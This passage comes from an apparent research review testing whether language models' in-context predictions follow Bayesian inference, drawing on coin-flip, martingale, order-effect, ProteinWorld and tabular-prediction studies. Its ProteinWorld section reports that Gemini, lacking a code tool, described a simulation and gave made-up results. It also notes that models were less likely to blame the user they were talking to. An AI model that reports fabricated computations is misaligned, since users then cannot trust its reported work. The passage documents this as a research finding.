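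For the first two statistics, they ran the same procedure 300 times on a Bayesian reference predictor, with a flat prior for coins, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. Replacing the flat prior with Beta(1,11) changed the range by only about 0.0001. The results were:

| Data | Observations | Generated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range; GPT-4 the main exception |
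| Coin | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Coin, Llama 2 and Mistral only | 100 | 1,000 | Strong drift towards one outcome |
| Measurements, mean −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only | 80 | 40 | Violations by both |

When the measurements had a mean of 0, the models often passed the consistency check on short continuations. GPT-3.5 passed with a mean of −1, but the measurements it generated had a variance of only 0.71. A Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 must predict with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise. GPT-3.5's predictions were therefore consistent over time but too narrow to match that Bayesian's predictions under any prior on the mean.

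The third test used a fair coin and short continuations, a setting where the models had mostly passed the first two tests. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty shrank too slowly as the number of observations grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the correct rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst, and they were the only models with instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests). This suggests that instruction tuning made the predictions less consistent, but the models also differed in other ways.

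The patient records contain two contexts, patients with fever and patients without it. The martingale property holds for each context whether a Bayesian pools data from the two contexts or treats them as unrelated, so this test cannot detect pooling.

### From violations to "not Bayesian"

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. By de Finetti's theorem, a Bayesian model of such data must be exchangeable, and so must have the martingale property. With enough data, the choice of reference prior makes little difference because all reasonable priors lead to almost the same posterior.

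Nothing in a transformer's architecture guarantees the martingale property, so the researchers expected small errors, and they also allowed for occasional lapses. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. They therefore based their main conclusions on fairly short continuations and removed outliers. An error in the first statistic is acceptable if it becomes negligible as the data grow. The error in the second must be well below 1/*n*, because that statistic determines the posterior variance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Their plots for coins show a tolerance of 0.1/*n*. After 25 heads in 50 flips, that is 0.002, compared with a posterior variance of 0.0047.

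The evidence supports their conclusion for the family of priors they tested, which assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and a set of measurements has a fixed mean. A model that predicts as if the bias or mean drifts could still be Bayesian, but its predictions would then be inconsistent with the prompt's description of the data. Most models also passed the tests on short coin continuations, so they may be approximately Bayesian over a limited range.

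### Pricing order effects in log loss

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models do not match an exact Bayesian predictor for every ordering of the data. They have revised the paper since first posting it in July 2025. In the current version, they argue that order effects are a matter of degree and should be measured by how much they increase log loss.

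Let *b* be the Bayesian prediction, *q<sub>g</sub>* the model's prediction when the observations appear in order *g*, and *q̄* the average of these predictions over many orders. The average gap to Bayes then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

*J* is the expected increase in log loss from using one arbitrary order instead of the average. It cannot be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

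Averaging a model's predictions across orders removes the disagreement between them but not an error they share. For example, suppose the correct probability of heads is 6/34, and a model predicts 0.10 after one order and 0.26 after another. The gap to Bayes averages 0.034 bits, and averaging the two predictions removes nearly all of it. If the predictions are 0.26 and 0.34 instead, the gap averages 0.062 bits, and averaging them removes only 0.004 bits because both are too high.

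Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, in versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The prompts were sequences with two or four possible symbols. The reference used a Beta(½,½) prior for two symbols and its equivalent for four. After 256 observations in a single order, the gap to Bayes was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger with two symbols, and 0.039 and 0.022 with four. Predictions averaged over orders differed from the reference by the following amounts, in bits:

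| Observations | Two symbols, 7B | Two symbols, 14B | Four symbols, 7B | Four symbols, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The averaged predictions are clearly close to the reference. But the table gives KL divergences from the model to the reference, the opposite direction from the single-order figures, so subtracting one from the other does not give *J* exactly. In all of these comparisons, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's predictions so that no symbol had a probability near zero.

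A loss of 0.020 bits per prediction is small, but the reference loses only roughly 0.003 bits per flip after 256 flips from not knowing the coin's bias. It loses roughly 0.02 after 32. Given the flips in a single order, the 7B model therefore predicts about as well after 256 flips as the reference does after 32, so it fails to use much of the evidence.

A close match after 256 observations is also weak evidence of Bayesian inference, since the raw frequency of each symbol predicts almost equally well by then. After four flips, the 7B model's averaged predictions are 0.13 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to the raw frequencies, so the model apparently smooths its counts. But its predictions are almost as close to those under a flat prior as to the reference, so the prior cannot be determined from these data.

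Predictions matched Bayesian inference less closely when the prompt listed inputs and outcomes as digits and the model had to predict the next outcome. With one input and the examples in a single order, the gap between the 7B model's predictions and the Bayesian ones fell from 0.39 bits after 25 examples to 0.13 after 100. With two inputs, it fell from 0.67 to 0.32. After 100 examples with one input, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.988 with the Bayesian one, so most of the remaining error was probably in the shape of the predicted distribution.

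The effect of order varied widely on ordinary language tasks. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples lowered the 7B model's log loss by only 0.003 bits and did not significantly change its accuracy. When the prompts contained pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging over orders lowered the log loss by 0.15 bits per token for the 7B Qwen model but only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of the loss across random orders was about 11% of the mean loss in its experiments.

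### Position encoding as a source of order effects

Most transformers receive information about each token's position. Chlon and colleagues tested how this information affects the predictions of the 7B Qwen model by restarting the position numbers at the beginning of each example in the prompt, without changing the weights or the text. The variance of the predictions across orderings of the examples fell by a factor of about 21, but the log loss rose by 0.029 bits, so the more consistent predictions were less accurate. The model was not trained with position numbers that restart in this way, which may explain the drop in accuracy.

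They also trained small transformers on coin flips with no position encoding or with one of four common kinds. Without an encoding, the predictions were identical in every order up to rounding error. With an encoding, the variance across orders was tiny, between 10<sup>−8</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup>, but many orders of magnitude larger than without one. The result without an encoding follows from the design, because these networks combined information from all the flips in a way that ignores order unless an encoding supplies it. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so order matters even without a position encoding. The experiments show that position encoding is one source of order effects, but not that it is the only one.

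Training can also make a transformer nearly insensitive to the order of its prompt, even when its architecture does not guarantee this. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) trained an ordinary left-to-right transformer on data with known priors, and reshuffling the prompt barely changed the model's predictions.

### Both results can hold

The two papers' conclusions seem opposed partly because they measure different things. Chlon and colleagues supplied all the observations and measured the model's next prediction, whereas Falck and colleagues let the model build on its own output, a process in which a small bias accumulates.

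A model can predict the next flip very well and still lack the martingale property. Suppose a model has seen 50 heads in 100 flips and always gives heads a probability 0.01 above the Bayesian value. The error adds 0.0003 bits to its expected log loss on the next flip, far less than any gap measured for Qwen2.5. If the model then generates 1,000 flips and treats each one as data, the extra heads push its later predictions up further, and its probability of heads rises on average from 0.51 to 0.534. With 200 such continuations, the first statistic would probably detect the drift.

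Falck and colleagues already reshuffled the observations before each continuation for the first two statistics, so averaging over the order of the prompt would not have made the failing models pass. They did not average over the order of the generated flips at each step, and doing so might have reduced the drift. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) hints at this, since permuting the labels in its prompts reduced the difference between predictions made with and without additional data points.

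Falck and colleagues refute the claim that these models keep following an exchangeable Bayesian model as they generate their own continuations. They do not refute the claim that a model's next prediction is close to a Bayesian one, which Chlon and colleagues support with measurements on simple sequences of symbols. The title of Chlon and colleagues' paper overstates their results, because "Bayesian in expectation" describes an average over orderings of the sequence, which a user could compute only by running the model many times.

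### When order carries information

Sensitivity to order is an error only if order is irrelevant to the task. In a task where the first example had a special meaning, Chlon and colleagues found that restarting the position numbers raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. They also exclude chronologies and step-by-step reasoning from averaging, since shuffling these changes the task.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tests both cases with models that predict people's responses in psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of earlier trials was irrelevant to the current choice. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed across 50 random shuffles. The other experiment used a staircase procedure, in which each response determines the next trial. Shuffling destroys this connection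 between trials, so it should change a good model's predictions.

An order effect can be reasonable even when the model is told that all the flips come from one coin, because a reader may doubt that. After 16 heads followed by 16 tails, a Bayesian who gave one chance in a million to a switch of coins after the sixteenth flip, with a flat prior on each coin's bias, should favour a switch by 69 to 1. The probability of heads on the next flip is then about 0.06, compared with 0.50 if there were only one coin. Random shuffles rarely produce such patterns, so they are a fairer test of exchangeability for a pretrained model than chosen orders. To judge whether an order effect is large, a tester can follow *Order Matters* (2025) and compare the change from reordering the same examples with the change from replacing them.

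### Related tests on newer models

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They asked each model for a long list of answers to the same multiple-choice question, each drawn at random according to the model's probabilities for the options. On a question from a test of common sense, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given separately reduced the shift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

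Kim and colleagues point out that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it. They still suggest that the model reaches a coherent belief, but only after some answers. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful for lists without starting answers. On the common-sense test, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when its answer was taken from the averages of such lists. Starting the lists with five answers brought this back to 78%. The more complicated prompt may explain part of the difference, but the probabilities can settle on something other than what the model would normally answer. Kim and colleagues also did not repeat the coin and measurement tests, so their study does not show whether newer models would pass them.

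*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested a different requirement on GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. When a model reasons about one fixed claim, its initial confidence should not predict whether its confidence will rise or fall. This applies to any Bayesian, whether or not the data are exchangeable. In 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject, confidence that began high tended to rise relative to confidence that began low. Another language model estimated the confidence from the text. Random errors in its first estimates would tend to produce the opposite pattern, but the result could be partly an artefact if the estimating model rated longer arguments as more confident.

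## Comparing a pretrained model's updates with a known posterior

Shuffling tests and tests of the martingale property check only whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another. An experimenter who generates the data can also calculate the right answer and check the model's predictions against it. The model's own prior is still unknown, so a wrong prediction can come from a prior that doesn't fit the experiment or from a mistake in updating it.

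### Two ways to read a prediction

A tester can read the probability that a model assigns to "heads" as the next token, or ask the model to write the probability as a number. The two values can differ even when the model has extracted the same information from the prompt.

If the prompt is a record of the coin's 32 flips, 5 of them heads, a Bayesian model with a flat prior gives "heads" a next-token probability of 0.18. A chat model asked to predict the next flip may put nearly all its probability on "tails", because tails is the best single guess. If asked for the probability of heads, it may write 0.16, the raw frequency. Only the first of these three probabilities is a direct reading of the posterior predictive.

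Next-token probabilities also depend on the model's vocabulary. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, and every model gives some probability to words other than "heads" and "tails", so testers rescale the two probabilities to sum to one. Asking the model to write a number avoids these problems, but the model then has to convert its expectation into digits. It usually samples those digits, so the same question can produce different numbers.

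### Biased coins

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read next-token probabilities from small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. They averaged across 50 prompt wordings, such as "I tossed a coin, and it fell on".

Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads, and stating the coin's bias in the prompt did little to change this. Told that a coin lands on heads 20% of the time, a Bayesian who trusted the statement would predict 0.20, and one who doubted it would still move towards 0.20. Models without instruction tuning generally kept giving heads a probability of 0.6 to 0.8, regardless of the bias stated in the prompt. Instruction-tuned models did slightly better, mainly for coins that always or never land heads.

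Actual flips affected predictions much more than descriptions did. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but Llama 3.1 8B's predictions still did not reach the coin's true bias even after 100. Larger models did no better, and in Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model often used the flips less well than smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor priors rather than faulty updates. Their own analysis of the updates makes this doubtful.

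### A bad prior or a bad update

To study updating, they changed the coin halfway through the prompt. The first 50 flips had a 0.75 probability of heads and the next 50 had 0.25. They then fitted a rule that multiplies the old counts by a discount γ before adding each new flip. If the prior has mean *m* and is worth κ flips, the rule's prediction after *n* flips is

$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{\gamma^{n}\kappa m+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}x_i}{\gamma^{n}\kappa+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{\,n-i}}$$

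where *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for a coin with a fixed bias. With a smaller γ, the flips never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ) flips' worth of evidence, however long the prompt. The fitted values, with this limit in brackets, were:

| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 (2.0 flips) | 0.31 (1.4 flips) |
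| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 (8.4 flips) | 0.47 (1.9 flips) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 (3.2 flips) | 0.91 (11.2 flips) |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 (1.5 flips) | |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 (8.2 flips) | |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Even the model with the longest memory effectively used about 11 flips out of 100, and OLMoE gave two thirds of the weight to the latest flip.

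The effect of a bad prior fades as the prompt grows, but the effect of discounting earlier flips doesn't. Suppose a model starts from Beta(7,3), which favours heads, and sees 5 heads in 32 flips. It should predict heads with probability 12/42, or 0.29, compared with 0.18 from a flat prior. After ten times as many flips with the same share of heads, the two predictions are 0.17 and 0.16. If a coin's true probability of heads is 0.2, a learner with a discount of γ = 0.88 makes predictions that keep varying by about 0.10 around that value. Without the discount, the typical error falls to about 0.02 after 320 flips.

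A learner that discounts old flips and a learner with an informative prior can make nearly the same prediction on a single prompt. Suppose the 32 flips are 23 tails, then 5 heads, then 4 tails. A learner with a flat prior and a discount of 0.9 per flip gives heads a probability of 0.28, and a learner with a Beta(7,3) prior and no discount gives 0.29. If the order of the flips is reversed, the first learner's prediction drops to 0.04 and the second's stays at 0.29.

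Discounting old flips can be correct if the coin's bias changes, because an ideal observer of a changing quantity also gives less weight to old data, by an amount that depends on how fast the quantity changes. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found that a discount below 1 described language models' updates better than ordinary Bayesian updating did, and that its size varied between models. Their dice and normal distributions had parameters that shifted over time. To show that a model forgets too much, a tester needs either a source with fixed parameters or an ideal observer of the changing source to compare the model with.

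Chlon and colleagues used fixed sources, and their results suggest a milder discount, though for a different model. They measured a gap of 0.020 bits for the 7B Qwen model after 256 observations of two symbols. If discounting caused the whole gap, γ would be about 0.94.

The value of γ also depends on the formula, so discounts fitted with different formulas are not comparable. *Forgetting as a Feature* (2026) raises the whole previous posterior to the power γ before applying Bayes' rule to the next observation. This pulls the posterior towards a flat distribution, whereas the rule for counts only discards old evidence. After a long run of heads with γ = 0.5, raising the posterior to a power predicts heads with probability 0.75, while the rule for counts predicts heads with a probability close to 1.

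Fitting *m*, κ and γ gives the Bayesian hypothesis a lot of freedom. A fitted prior is still compatible with Bayes' rule for a fixed coin, but if the tester fits a new one for every model and every wording, they can attribute almost any early error to the prior. Fitting a discount is a larger departure because it drops the assumption of a fixed coin. The hypothesis becomes more testable if the tester fits these numbers on some prompts and uses them to predict the model's answers on others.

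Discounting would also complicate a test of pooling. If a code name occurred 20 times near the start of a prompt, a model that discounts old text would treat the name as rare. Its prediction for that name might then be close to the group average, which would look like too much pooling.

### Larger models in longer conversations

Larger Pythia models did no better with coins, but size seems to help on other tasks. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared pretrained models from five families. The larger and more capable ones generally updated their probabilities for propositions more consistently with Bayes' theorem when the prompt supplied evidence.

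In 2026, researchers tested seven LLaMA and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in conversations where evidence arrived one piece at a time. They recorded the next-token probabilities of lettered answers. Because models are sometimes biased toward a particular letter, the researchers repeated each question with the letters reassigned and averaged the results. Averaging cancels the bias if it adds the same amount to a letter regardless of which answer the letter labels.

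In a coin task, the larger models gave more extreme probabilities than the Bayesian reference. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it told the models to predict the next flip and answer only A or B. A model that simply picked the more likely side would therefore look overconfident.

The error also depended on how the flips were grouped into messages. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error was 0.26 when each flip came in its own message, 0.15 when they came ten to a message, and 0.18 when all 100 came in one. In each case, the prompt also stated the total numbers of heads and tails. Neither a prior over the coin's bias nor a discount on old flips explains this difference.

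Another task is closer to inference about a group. The researchers used real film ratings to define four kinds of viewer. The prompt gave each kind's share of viewers and average ratings for 50 films, with the titles replaced by labels. The model then saw a new viewer's ratings one by one and had to infer the kind of viewer and predict the rating of another film. This resembles inferring the kind of bag from the flips of one coin.

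The table gives the total variation distance from the reference, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, for identical predictions, to 1.

| Model | Kind of viewer | Rating of the further film |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.51 | 0.57 |
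| Qwen 32B | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The models gave the true kind of viewer less probability than the reference did, and the smallest models were among the furthest off. Larger models inferred the kind better but were further from the reference on the rating. Telling a model which kind it had inferred modestly improved some of its rating predictions, but not for every model.

The researchers interpret this as a gap between inferring something and using it. But the rating comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt left out how each kind of viewer rated the further film, which the reference uses for its prediction. The ratings were omitted so that the models couldn't look up the answer, but this meant the models could only guess from labelled features that the films shared. The larger models' greater distance may mean that they guessed more confidently rather than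 that they made less use of what they had inferred.

The other two tasks, judging who was at fault in a personal dispute and how urgent a patient's symptoms were, have no exact posterior, but the models show the same tendency towards extremes on them. Each model mislabelled between 54% and 95% of the "urgent" cases, often as "emergency". In the disputes, models were also less likely to blame a user they were talking to than the same person in a plain account of the facts.

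### Bets, animals and invented proteins

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models with and without reasoning, the ability to write out intermediate steps before answering. They first checked whether the probabilities the models wrote obeyed the basic rules of probability.

The researchers looked for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and in a separate chat an 88% probability that it would not. At those prices, someone who bought a bet paying $1 on each outcome would spend $1.23 and get back $1. Other questions covered nested events, such as a share price falling below $150 or below $140, or described the same event in different words.

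When each question had its own chat, more than half of the probability judgments broke the rules in almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The high rate across chats is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the test counted any deviation, however small, and the models sampled their answers at random, so a model could break the rules just by giving two different answers to the same question. Some of the pairs also weren't equivalent. For example, a court can block a regulation temporarily without striking it down.

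Filbry and colleagues next used the guessing game 20 Questions, with 40 animals as targets. There is no objective probability that an otter "fits" a given answer, so they built the reference from each model's own probability estimates. Suppose a model evaluates three answers separately and gives each a probability of 0.9 for an otter and 0.5 for a beaver. Multiplying these gives 0.73 and 0.13, so if only these two animals remain, the otter should have a probability of 0.85. If the model instead evaluates all three answers together and gives 0.9 for the otter and 0.6 for the beaver, the otter gets only 0.60. The test measures whether a model combines its own estimates correctly, even if those estimates are wrong.

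The last test, ProteinWorld, has an external correct answer. A language model invented the names of proteins, their attributes and the experiments that measure them, and a program drew the numbers at random. The prompt gave the prior, every distribution and the results so far, and the model being tested had to write the posterior probability of each protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals one normally distributed attribute exactly, so applying Bayes' rule requires only the normal density formula. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and the experiments are noisy, so the calculation requires simulation.

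In a simple example with four proteins, the two plausible ones had means of −0.78 and 0.94 and variances of 0.43 and 0.81. At the measured value of −1.47, their densities are 0.354 and 0.012, which gives odds of 29 to 1 in favor of the first. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B picked the right protein but gave odds of only 1.8 to 1. With reasoning, it wrote out each density and reached the exact answer.

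The next table covers this example and a hard one that Filbry and colleagues gave to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column is the KL divergence from the reference to the model's answer, calculated from the published probabilities.

| Version | Model and mode | Probability of the likeliest protein | Correct value | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma, no reasoning | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.46 |
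| Simple | Gemma, reasoning | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.00 |
| Hard | Gemini, reasoning | 0.102 | 0.360 | 1.55 |
| Hard | Gemini, reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.360 | 7.1 |
| Hard | Gemini, reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.360 | 0.001 |

In the hard example, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognized that it needed simulation. Without a way to run code, it described a simulation and reported made-up results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the averages and gave a probability of zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 0.16 and 0.26. The divergence of 7.1 bits depends on replacing those zeros with one in a million, as Filbry and colleagues did in scoring. With a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein.

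The full experiments showed the same pattern. Five open models without reasoning diverged substantially from the reference after a few observations, both in 20 Questions and in simple ProteinWorld. They also used their beliefs to choose the next question or experiment, and by the end they gave the right answer at least 0.30 less probability than a Bayesian program that made its own choices did. In the three models with a reasoning mode, reasoning nearly eliminated the divergence in simple ProteinWorld. In 20 Questions, the best of these three, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic mistakes or calculations that ran out of space.

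Part of the improvement in 20 Questions could come from the way the researchers read the answers. They used next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no" when the models answered without reasoning, but used numbers the models wrote when they answered with reasoning. ProteinWorld doesn't have this problem, because the models wrote numbers in both modes.

### Written calculation and the forward pass

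These results address a different question from the one about in-context learning. The hypothesis of in-context Bayesian inference concerns a single forward pass, in which the network processes the text so far and produces probabilities for the next token. A reasoning model solves a ProteinWorld problem over thousands of passes. It writes down Bayes' rule and calculates one density after another, storing the intermediate results as text that later passes can use.

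A model's ability to do Bayesian statistics doesn't show that its next-token probabilities follow Bayes' rule when it is given a list of coin flips. If it can run code, a current model could fit a hierarchical regression in Stan and report predictions that match the reference almost perfectly, but the match wouldn't show how the network pools evidence on its own.

The failures without reasoning don't refute the hypothesis either. To write the posterior in ProteinWorld, a model has to compute exponentials from stated means and variances and express the result in digits, without intermediate steps. Predicting a list of flips requires none of this, so a network could have learned to do it well from the many sequences in its training text and still be unable to do that arithmetic in one go.

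Testing in-context inference requires switching off reasoning and tools and reading next-token probabilities. Reasoning is standard in the strongest current models, and many of them are offered without access to token probabilities, so most of these tests use smaller or older open models. Unlike reasoning and tools, fine-tuning on Bayesian answers changes the weights and may improve the forward pass itself.

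### Regression and the number of columns

Hierarchical regression also requires a model to read numbers, and early results were encouraging. In 2024, researchers reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 could predict a numerical outcome from examples in a prompt about as well as standard methods such as random forests. But accuracy on a few small problems does not show that a model can handle many inputs. In Chlon and colleagues' tests, the 7B Qwen model's predictions were already further from the Bayesian predictions with two inputs than with one.

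Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, directly studied the effect of the number of inputs, using classification rather than regression tasks. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) a table of labelled examples and asked it to label further rows in a single response without tools. They recorded only the labels it chose, not its probabilities.

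Some of the data sets were already in the model's weights. To find these, Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every example of one category from the prompt and asked about rows from that category. A method that learns only from the prompt cannot give the right answer, but Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly for two well-known data sets, one on irises and one on breast cancer. Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded such data sets from the main analysis, which left 11 of 19.

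They then tested several common explanations for poor performance on tables:

- Moving the categories apart until they no longer overlapped helped Claude only a little, while the other methods succeeded.
- Adding a column that contained the answer brought Claude's accuracy to or near the maximum in most cases, even with up to 60 other columns, so it could read the table.
- Rounding the numbers to one decimal place made no difference.
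- Asking for a quarter as many labels at a time did not help either.

Claude did worse with more columns, while eight standard methods did as well or better. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested this by replacing the original columns with random mixtures of them, varying the number of mixtures from one up to the original number of columns. From about 16 columns, Claude was no better on most data sets than always guessing the most common category. The same happened when they expanded two-column problems to as many as 64 columns, where the extra columns were only further mixtures of the original two and added no new information.

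With two columns, Claude's labels matched a Gaussian process's on 91.6% of test points. This is little evidence for the Bayesian hypothesis, because copying the label of the single nearest example, which involves no prior or posterior, matched Claude's labels on 91.0%. On the main data sets, most of which had more columns, none of 252 versions of standard methods agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of the labels. Randomly replacing some of a method's answers with the most common category, at a rate that depended on the number of columns, raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. Claude's errors were therefore not simply those of a standard method with this kind of guessing added.

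These experiments mainly tested one model, and newer models may do better. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested a large Qwen model, but only on the two-column problems, where it too resembled distance-based methods.

In hierarchical regression, a failure to handle several inputs can look like a failure to pool. A model that cannot fit one context with ten inputs will miss the hierarchical prediction however it uses the other contexts. A tester would first have to show that the model can fit a single context with the same number of inputs. The existing pooling experiments avoid this problem by keeping their tasks small. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave GPT-3 one input per machine, and Kapatsinski's strings contained no numbers.

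Even one or two numerical inputs may make a test too imprecise. In the code-name example where the contexts differed most, ignoring all the other contexts made predictions only 0.08 bits worse. If the rival predictions in a regression differ by a similar amount, errors as large as the 7B Qwen model's (0.13 bits with one input and 0.32 with two) could easily hide the difference. Two-valued tokens are safer because the same model came much closer to the reference on them.

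## Inferring a model's beliefs and computations

A model's predictions can match a Bayesian reference for different reasons. To narrow these down, researchers can recover the prior and posterior that the predictions imply, using only text the model generates. They can also read or alter the model's activations.

### Two posteriors with the same average prediction

Comparing average predictions can miss differences in beliefs about the coefficients. In the earlier example from Aswadi and colleagues, a bell-shaped prior and a sparse one lead to the same average prediction. The only data point has both inputs and the outcome equal to 1. With almost no noise, this fixes the sum of the two coefficients at 1 but gives no information about their difference. The most plausible coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 under the bell-shaped prior, while the sparse prior favors one coefficient near 1 and the other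 near 0.

If the new input is 1 and −1, the outcome is the first coefficient minus the second. Outcomes near 0 are the most likely under the bell-shaped prior, while under the sparse prior the outcome is probably close to 1 or −1. Comparing full predictive distributions would therefore distinguish the two priors here, but it wouldn't with coins, because the prediction for the next flip depends only on the posterior mean.

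### Reading a posterior from continuations

Predictive Monte Carlo estimates the distribution of the parameter itself. For a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases, Aswadi and colleagues used these steps:

1. Give the transformer a prompt, such as 32 flips with 5 heads.
2. Let it generate 450 more flips, sampling each one from its own predictions and adding it to the prompt.
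3. Compute the share of heads among all 482 flips. This is one draw of the coin's bias.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times from the same prompt. The spread of the 1,000 shares is the transformer's posterior.
5. Start from an empty prompt to get its prior.

Like Falck and colleagues' test of uncertainty, the method relies on the fact that if a Bayesian predictor continued the flips endlessly, many times over, the share of heads would vary across continuations according to its posterior. Stopping each continuation after 450 flips makes little difference, since an exact Bayesian predictor's shares would have a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the true posterior, Beta(6,28).

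The transformer's draws closely followed the flat prior when the prompt was empty and Beta(6,28) after the 32 flips. Aswadi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the transformer stores the training prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

They then applied the method to transformers trained on a fixed list of tasks. For urns with balls of 12 colours, each draw was the set of colour shares in a completed sequence. For regression, the researchers supplied random inputs, the transformer generated the outcomes, and ordinary least squares on the completed list gave the coefficients. For Markov chains, each draw was a table of how often each symbol followed each other symbol. With short lists of training tasks, they found:

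| Task | Tasks on the list | Prior | Posterior, task on the list | Posterior, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 8 | Matches the list | Matches the memorizing predictor's | Similar match |
| Regression | 8 | Matches the list | Matches the memorizing predictor's | Matches neither reference |
| Markov chains | 4 | Matches the list | Matches, but less clearly | Similar, but less clearly |

With longer lists, the posteriors moved towards those of the generalizing predictor, as the task-diversity threshold implies. In the urn task, the method detected this change from the posteriors, whereas comparing the transformer's predictions on prompts of 16 balls had missed it.

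### Why the method depends on exchangeability

The share of heads in a long continuation is a draw of a coin's bias only if the continuation resembles flips of a single coin. De Finetti's theorem guarantees this when the transformer's predictions are exchangeable. The martingale property is also enough, because it makes the continuation exchangeable in the long run. For Markov chains, the probability of a sequence must instead depend only on its first symbol and on how often each ordered pair of adjacent symbols occurs, so AABA and ABAA must be equally likely. Every symbol must also keep recurring.

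The output of predictive Monte Carlo can look like a posterior even when the predictor does not follow Bayes' rule. Exponential smoothing, the forecasting rule from the section on consistency, has the martingale property but is not exchangeable, so no prior over a coin's bias produces its predictions. If its current probability of heads is 0.18, then 18% of its long continuations end in an unbroken run of heads and 82% in an unbroken run of tails. Predictive Monte Carlo would therefore return a posterior that gives 18% probability to a coin that always lands heads and 82% to one that always lands tails.

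Aswadi and colleagues did not check any of these conditions for their transformers. They argue that a match with a known posterior is enough confirmation. This is reasonable, but it makes the method most trustworthy when the answer is already known. When the regression posterior for a new task matched neither reference, they could not tell whether the transformer had an unusual posterior or the method had failed.

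Testing the conditions takes a lot of computation. Other researchers have tested them on TabPFN, a network for small tables that descends from the prior-data fitted networks of Müller and colleagues. TabPFN violates the martingale property, and tests of a weaker condition were inconclusive because they need so many generated sequences. Aswadi and colleagues leave open whether the method works for language models. The long continuations in Falck and colleagues' tests are a reason to doubt that it does, since drift would change the shares of heads and could be mistaken for uncertainty about the coin's bias.

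### Eliciting a prior by repeated prompting

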